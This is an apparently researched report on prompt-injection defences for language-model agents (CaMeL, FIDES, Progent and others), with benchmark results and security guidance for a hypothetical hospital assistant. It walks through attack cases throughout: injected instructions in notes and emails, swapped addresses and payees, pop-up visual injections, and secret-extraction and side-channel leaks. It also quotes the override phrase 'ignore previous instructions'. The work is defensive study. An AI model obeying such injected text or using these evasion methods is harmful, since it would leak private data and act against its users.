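address = extract("email address", note)
budget = open_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The `extract` line calls the quarantined model, whose answer must have the form of an email address. A program called the interpreter carries out the plan, calls the tools, and records where every value came from and who may read it. Here, `address` came from the note, and the permitted readers of `budget` might be the user and two colleagues.

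Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that the developer wrote in advance. The policy receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might allow the call if the user typed the recipient's address, or if the address belongs to someone who already has permission to read the attachment. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

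An attacker might add an instruction to the note telling the system to forward the whole inbox. The privileged model wrote the plan before the system opened the note, and the plan has no step that reads the inbox. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tools to carry it out, so the instruction has no effect, even if the policy is badly written.

The attacker might instead replace the address in the note with their own. The plan is still correct, but without a policy the interpreter would send the budget to the attacker. With the policy above, the system detects that the address came from the note and doesn't belong to a permitted reader, so it asks the user whether to send the file. The user may well approve, because people who ask an assistant to look up an address often don't know it themselves.

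| What the note contains | Two models without a policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An order to forward the inbox | No effect | No effect |
| A false address, for a private file | The attacker gets the file | The system asks the user |
| A false address, for a file anyone may read | The attacker gets the file | The attacker gets the file |
| A new client's real address, for a private file | The client gets the file | The system asks the user |

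The policy treats the attacker and the new client alike because the records include where an address came from but not whether it is correct. If the developer trusts meeting notes, the system will send the file to either of them without asking first.

### What the guarantee depends on

CaMeL stops the order to forward the inbox by keeping the note away from the planner. Its protection against false data depends on the policies and on accurate records of where each value came from. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that such designs generally trust whatever the user types. If someone tricks the user into pasting a poisoned document, the system will treat the attacker's text as the user's own.

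CaMeL isn't designed to prevent injections that only change what the user reads, such as a false summary. It can also leak information through the pattern of its actions. Suppose a plan visits a public web page only if a private note mentions a merger. No private text leaves the system, but the page's owner can infer from the visit that the note mentions a merger. CaMeL's developers demonstrated an indirect leak and another in which an attacker deliberately triggers an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes the problem partly to the use of Python, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to predict where information can flow.

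Because each policy covers a single tool call, it cannot easily express a requirement about the whole task. For example, a company may want any incident ticket that its security agent opens to be closed eventually. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the plan into a map of every state the program could reach and checks the rules against it before any tool runs. One such rule is

always (computer isolated ⇒ response team approved the isolation).

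If a plan breaks this rule, the system shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the check may reject some safe plans because it assumes a loop could run any number of times.

### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL needs a complete plan before it reads anything. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time and labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines several pieces, the result counts as untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one report, and Ben, Chris and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chris may read a summary of both.

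Once a planner has read untrusted text, the policy may block it from taking consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores such text under a name, as in the dual-model pattern, and gives the planner only the name. If the planner needs information from the text, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, so the answer cannot contain an instruction, although it may be false.

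On AgentDojo, the public set of agent tasks, FIDES stopped every injection when it had suitable policies. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against all the planners they tested, including FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding untrusted text therefore made the policies interfere less with ordinary work.

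*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, without changing the agent. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A separate program compares each update with the current list. An update that allows no new calls takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval, so fooling the model is not enough for an attacker to widen the agent's permissions. A developer can have the system approve every update automatically, but this removes the protection.

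In the Progent paper's own tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. But Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, which matters in the meeting-note example. Nobody knows the address at the start, so the list might have to permit sending the budget to anyone. After the agent reads the note, the model might narrow the permission to the address in it. That change needs no approval, even if the address is the attacker's.

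### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers reported that, with OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within their threat model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Usefulness fell much more in later tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used 57 AgentDojo tasks and an attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds. The attacker saw only how often an injection had worked and did not know which defence it faced. Besides CaMeL and Progent, the researchers tested DRIFT, which plans a sequence of tool calls and has a language model judge departures from it, and their own design, ROPE. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, comes from untrusted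 text. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the adaptive attacker's success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% / 52.4% | 77.2% / 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% / 7.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% / 6.4% | 50.9% / 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% / 4.4% | 66.7% / 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% / 0.0% | 52.6% / 1.8% |

CaMeL kept attack success below 2% on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, but on four of them it also completed the fewest tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, task completion fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. Ma and colleagues used the developers' code and policies, so part of the difference from the original results probably comes from the models. The model has to write a correct program for the whole task in advance, which is hard, and o3 may have been better at it.

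The 1.8% for CaMeL on GPT-5.4-mini is seven successful attacks out of 389, all in travel tasks. In these cases, the attacker may only have had to change the agent's advice, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. The figures for Progent and DRIFT are lower limits because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test.

The loss was larger on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out because it would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tasks. An earlier study found that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks.

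How much protection costs depends on how much the user leaves open. Some requests name the action and all its details. Others, such as "do everything on my to-do list", let outside text determine the action. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 32% of cases with fully specified requests and 79% of cases with open ones. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept both rates at or below 11% on three models, including this one. Progent and DRIFT did so partly because their policies and plans for open requests often allowed only tools that read, in which case the agent couldn't have carried out the to-do list either. ROPE instead relied on its rule against sensitive arguments from untrusted text. (Only 24 attack cases involved open requests, so these rates are rough.)

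Many everyday requests fall between these extremes. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had changed the payee. The altered bill contained nothing that looked like an instruction, so the detector PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A rule that only the user may name a payee would have stopped the payment, but it would also block genuine bills unless the user typed in the account number.

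### An attack designed for Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a security company, tested Progent against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker targeted the language model that updates the list of permissions, presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The researchers ran the tests three times, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the updater.

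| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried only one adapted template, and their results have not been peer-reviewed. They also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal through actions that Progent already allows, such as sending a file to a false address.

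In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

There is therefore much less evidence for these designs than there is against detectors and training defences. Nasr and colleagues did not test such systems. Narisetty and colleagues call for a standard, independent evaluation of all of them, with optimised attacks and an attacker who knows the policy.

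### Filtering a secret out of the answers

Simple code can also check a system's output. Developers sometimes put passwords or access codes in the system message, where users may be able to extract them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three such secrets in the instructions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next round. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence and two that combined several defences. The table shows when each defence used alone allowed a nearly complete leak.

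| Defence | Round of the nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the instructions in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the answers | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter blocked any answer that contained pieces of the system message. Nothing leaked in three runs with the filter alone or in three runs with all the defences combined. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

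This result is weaker than it looks because the filter checked for nearly the same things that the researchers counted as leaks. They counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of at least seven words from the system message, and the filter would block any such answer. If the model had spelt out a code letter by letter or encoded it, the answer could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for reworded secrets, though that check would not be a fixed rule.

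They also found that an attacker could learn about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, without seeing the secret in any answer. A filter on the text does not prevent this and may help the attacker, because a blocked answer can confirm a guess, as happens with filters for training data.

A developer gets a stronger guarantee by keeping the secret out of the prompt. The model can call a separate program that holds the password and looks up records. An attacker may still misuse the look-up, but cannot make the model reveal the password, because the model never received it.

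### Agents that work through a screen

Policies like those of CaMeL and Progent work best when an action has a clear form. A call to `send_email` names the recipient, so a program can check who that is. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may click at a position, and a program can't determine from the position alone what the click will do.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested attacks on web agents by adding pop-ups to copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked harmless, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, but its button led to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a malicious download. The button's destination did not appear on the screen. An attacker who knew the defence could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds.

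On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both on agents that saw only the screen and on agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. All the agents used small open models, and even without adaptation the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on undefended agents. The study covered 11 defence configurations, which used detectors, warnings in the prompt or a guard that checks each action, and none enforced fixed limits in code.

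The guard, DeAction, comes closest to the designs above because it examines the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text, but it uses a language model to judge whether each action fits the user's task. On agents that saw only the screen, attack success rose from 60.9% to 88.3% once the attacker adapted to the guard. On the other agents, attack success was 74.1%, and the guard raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

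A fixed rule could stop these attacks however the attacker worded the pop-up, because it would not depend on recognising the pop-up as malicious. The browser could block program downloads, password entry and any site outside an approved list. However, the agent could then no longer log in for its user or compare prices at an unapproved shop.

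## Practical guidance for building a secure language system

Developers who build on a language model cannot block every attack, so they have to decide which harms to rule out and which risks to accept. Security agencies have published advice on making these choices, and most of it assumes that some attacks will succeed.

The choices depend on one another. For example, a hospital might plan to fine-tune a model on past messages from its patients, use it to read incoming email and draft replies, and sell access to it to other hospitals through an API.

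### What the official guidance asks builders to do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the broadest advice. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) covers a system's whole life, from planning to disposal. Before building anything, a team should work out how a model failure would affect the rest of the system and how to detect it, since the team can't rely on the model to report its own errors. NCSC accepts that complete security will never be possible.

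In the agency's later advice, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection with attacks that inject commands into databases. Programmers can prevent those attacks completely, but prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C therefore asks builders to reduce its likelihood and impact, mainly with safeguards in ordinary code, and to distrust any product that claims to stop it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

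In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and list defences along with their known weaknesses. They acknowledge that attackers can still extract supposedly unlearned data, that no watermark is robust under all circumstances, and that current defences against injection do not give full protection. They do not prescribe a procedure, and they leave each organisation to decide how much risk it can accept.

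OWASP (2026), an open-source security project, drew on expert opinion and thousands of real incidents to rank the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a system more power to act than is safe). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that expert opinion and incident records match closely on disclosure but not on injection. Injections may be rare so far, or victims may not notice them. In the 2025 edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* said it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

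OWASP's list of ten has no separate entry for model stealing, so a team that used only that list might overlook it. The NIST catalogue is better for finding attacks a team has missed, and NCSC's advice is more useful for designing the system.

### What the hospital has to protect, and from whom

The hospital has patients' messages and records, a model it hopes to sell, and the ability to send letters and change appointments. Its staff also need accurate summaries because they may act on them. Four groups of people can reach some part of the system.

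| Who | What they can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the hospital's email address | Send text that the assistant reads, usually without seeing its output | Prompt injection |
| Staff at customer hospitals | Send queries and read the answers | Training-data extraction, copying, jailbreaks |
| The hospital's own staff | Ask about patients | Seeing records they have no right to open |
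| Engineers and server administrators | Open the stored files | Theft of the weights, records or logs |

Some of these harms are permanent. Nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again or recover every copy of a stolen file, and a summary that omits an allergy may injure a patient. By contrast, a clerk can correct a wrong appointment if someone notices in time, and a rival's copy of the model costs the hospital sales. The hospital should therefore put the most effort into protecting patient text and preventing clinical errors, and accept more risk that someone copies the model.

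### Leaving patient text out of the weights

The hospital wanted to fine-tune on real messages so the assistant would learn how its staff write. But the same model will answer people at other hospitals, who have no right to read those messages. The NCSC advises owners to treat a model as a representation of its training data and to dispose of it as carefully as they would the data. If the model is trained on patient messages, every backup and test copy of its weights becomes as sensitive as the messages.

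It is safer to leave the messages out of the training data. Staff can write example replies about invented patients to teach the model tone and layout, and the system can look up real facts when it needs them (retrieval). When a clerk asks for a draft reply, ordinary code rather than the model checks the clerk's identity, fetches only the records the clerk may open for that patient, and adds them to the prompt. If the hospital corrects or deletes a record, the next look-up reflects the change, so nobody has to make the model unlearn anything.

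The code must check permissions before any text enters the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues point out that users can often get a model to repeat database rows or documents in its prompt by asking, even if the developer wanted only a general summary. Telling the model not to mention other patients is therefore a weak safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an attack in which a single poisoned document in a searchable collection changes the model's answers. The hospital should keep incoming email out of the shared guidelines that the assistant searches, and each customer's records should stay in that customer's own database.

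Retrieval makes prompts longer and answers slower, and the system will sometimes fetch the wrong record or miss the right one. Writing 2,000 examples at ten minutes each would also take about 333 hours.

To test the access rules, the hospital can put unique phrases in the records of invented patients. Testers then log in as staff who aren't allowed to open those records and try to make the assistant produce the phrases. Even if the testers fail, authorised staff can still misuse what they see, and the base model may have memorised personal data before the hospital obtained the model.

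If trials show that the assistant needs real messages after all, the hospital can scrub and deduplicate them, then fine-tune with patient-level differential privacy. This will make the model less accurate. The hospital could measure leakage with canaries, which are invented records that developers plant in the training data and then try to extract. Some canaries should appear once and others many times. If an attack recovers none of 300 canaries, its true success rate on similar records could still be about 1%.

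### Handling email from strangers

David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Senders can forge email addresses, so the hospital should treat every email as if a stranger had written it, and the model should not be able to open records or send letters in the hospital's name while processing one.

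The hospital can enforce this with the dual-model pattern. A model without tools reads each email and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of request and the preferred dates. For an appointment request, ordinary code finds free slots and prepares a reply for a clerk to check. The reply can go only to the contact address already on file. An instruction in an email to attach other patients' letters has no effect, because the form has no field for it.

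The program that displays the assistant's answers should also refuse to load images or links that the model wrote. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a manipulated model put private data into a web address. When the system requested that address, the attacker's server received the data.

An attacker can still make the model fill in the form wrongly. For example, hidden text in a forwarded letter might lead it to classify a report of chest pain as a billing question. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (2023), Martin R suggested putting a rules-based system on top of a model to prevent damaging actions. The hospital could send every email that mentions certain symptoms to a nurse, however the model classified it, and show staff the original text beside each summary. The symptom rule will miss misspelt or unusual descriptions, and busy staff may read only the summary,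 so some risk of clinical error remains.

A list of suspicious phrases would be much less useful than the list of symptoms, because patients describing chest pain are trying to be understood, while an attacker can, as David C warns, reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Markers around the email, an injection detector and a base model trained to resist injections all make attacks harder. The hospital should use them where they cost little, but should not give the assistant extra permissions because of them.

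Checking replies takes the most staff time. If 2,000 emails arrive each day and a clerk spends 20 seconds on each draft, that is about 11 hours of work. The hospital can reduce this by automatically sending confirmations with fixed wording, because the model writes no part of them.

Jailbreaks are less serious for this system. A user who bypasses the assistant's refusals probably gets text that other chat assistants would also write, so the hospital can rely on the base model's safeguards and test them with known jailbreaks. Those safeguards may wrongly refuse some medical questions and may miss a new jailbreak, but a jailbreak can't change which records the database will release.

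### Guarding the weights and the API

The choice of training data also determines how much protection the weights need. If the hospital fine-tuned a public base model on invented examples, a thief who copies the weights gets little more than the hospital's style of writing. If it used patient messages, the thief can try to extract those messages without facing query limits or output filters.

NCSC recommends protecting stored models and data with encryption, carefully protected keys, multi-factor authentication and, where necessary, a requirement that two people act together. Only people who need the files should have access, and the system should log every access and change. The advice also covers the research environment, because an attacker who learns a model's design there can build a similar model and use it to prepare attacks on the real one. These controls slow engineers down and will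 not stop every insider who has legitimate access. An outside team can test them, starting with an ordinary employee's login.

The hospital also has to check any model it downloads. Martin R warns that Pickle, a common format for storing models, lets a file run arbitrary code when someone opens it. Other formats, such as safetensors, do not allow this. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the file matches the one the publisher released.

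Some customers may want to install the model on their own servers, but that would give each of them the weights. NCSC says that an attacker who gets into one copy may find attacks that work on all the others. The hospital should therefore keep the model on its own servers and sell only access.

The API should return only text and should not offer log-probabilities or logit bias, because customers do not need either to draft letters. NCSC suggests adjusting the level of detail to the user's role, so an engineer looking for faults might see confidence scores that a clerk does not. Query limits help less. A customer with 300 staff who each send 40 queries a day needs a limit of at least 12,000, and in Khilar's experiments a small student model learned from only 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. Any limit that allows this customer's ordinary work would also let it collect 3,000 answers in a day.

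However, the hospital knows who its customers are, which a public chat service usually does not. It can verify each one, forbid distillation in the contract and ask about unusual traffic. It should not degrade the model's answers to make copies worse, because a confusing letter could harm a patient. To test its protection, the hospital can give testers an ordinary customer account and a month's queries, let them train a copy, and compare the copy with the original. A dishonest customer could probably still make a useful copy, and the hospital would then have to rely on the contract.

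### Defences that interfere with one another

Monitoring creates new sensitive data. NCSC advises operators to log queries so they can spot attacks and investigate them later. David C suggests the logs might include the model's full input and output. In a hospital, these logs contain patient details. One customer sending 12,000 queries a day would add more than four million queries a year to the logs, and the seller would be storing information about another hospital's patients.

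The hospital could keep the text of queries for two weeks under strict access rules and keep only account names, times, lengths and tool calls for longer. Alternatively, a customer could store the text and release it only for an investigation. Either choice makes copying harder to detect, because someone who collects answers slowly over several months may stand out only when an analyst compares the content of the queries. For this hospital, losing some ability to detect copying is probably better than keeping a second archive of patient text.

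It also should not fine-tune the assistant on the logs. Doing so would put patient text back into the weights, and the NCSC warns that learning from users' input gives attackers a way to change a model's behaviour.

Hiding the model's reasoning makes distillation less useful but removes something staff could use to check an answer. NCSC recognises the same conflict between protecting a model's output and letting users do a "sanity check". The hospital can hide the reasoning and link each statement in a draft to the supporting passage in the record, so that a clinician can check a dose or date against the source. The links do not show why the model left something out, so for important decisions the clinician still has to read the record.

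Several filters in a row may fail on the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector built on a language model may share weaknesses with the model it monitors. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 1%. But if 8% of attacks fool both, the second detector only reduces the share missed from 10% to 8%. It may also double the false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags a different 1% of the 2,000 daily emails, staff must check 40 harmless emails a day instead of 20. The hospital therefore needs to test the detectors together, and should prefer two that work in different ways.

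### A testing routine

Each test should start with a written claim that the testers could prove false. For the email system, the claim might be that no one who knows the design and can send 200 emails, but cannot see the assistant's drafts, can make it send patient text outside the hospital. The testers need the design, the rules in the code and a copy of the system filled with invented patient data. The hospital can follow NCSC's advice not to publish more technical detail than necessary, but it should not rely on secrecy when it judges whether the system is safe.

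The hospital can easily test its rules without running the language model. According to David C, an injection can do no more harm than an attacker with direct access to the model's tools could. A tester can therefore replace the model with a simple program that requests every harmful action available, such as opening another patient's record or sending a letter to a new address. If any request succeeds, the rules have a gap. The tester does not need to know how to write injections, and the hospital does not need to repeat the test for a new model unless the tools or rules change.

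To test for false summaries and wrongly sorted emails, people have to attack the real model. The testers might choose 30 situations and make up to 200 attempts at each, rewriting their injections after every failure. They should report how many situations they succeeded in on the first attempt, within ten attempts and within 200. Even if they succeed in none of the 30, they might still be able to succeed in up to about 10% of similar situations. Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers with more time, money or luck may succeed where evaluators failed. If the tests produce dangerous errors that staff do not catch, the hospital should stop using the model to sort clinical email.

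The hospital also has to measure how the same settings affect ordinary work. It should report what share of harmless emails the filters hold back, how many normal requests the assistant completes and how much time staff spend on checks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating such properties together, because a change that improves one often makes another worse. A stricter filter that stops a few more injections but delays 200 genuine emails a day could harm more patients than it protects.

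Some testing continues while the system is in use. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. If the code refuses to send a letter to an unknown address, it should alert someone who can switch the assistant off. While the assistant is off, clerks have to handle the email by hand, and the hospital should practise this in advance.

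The results apply only to the version that the hospital tested. NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new model, because it may behave quite differently, especially on inputs that the old one could barely handle. The hospital should therefore repeat the attacks whenever it or its supplier changes the model, or it adds a tool, an API option or a source of text. It should also test at regular intervals, since attackers develop new methods. Each round should include every attack that worked before and new ones written for the current version. The hospital also needs to keep the previous version so that it can switch back if the new one does worse.
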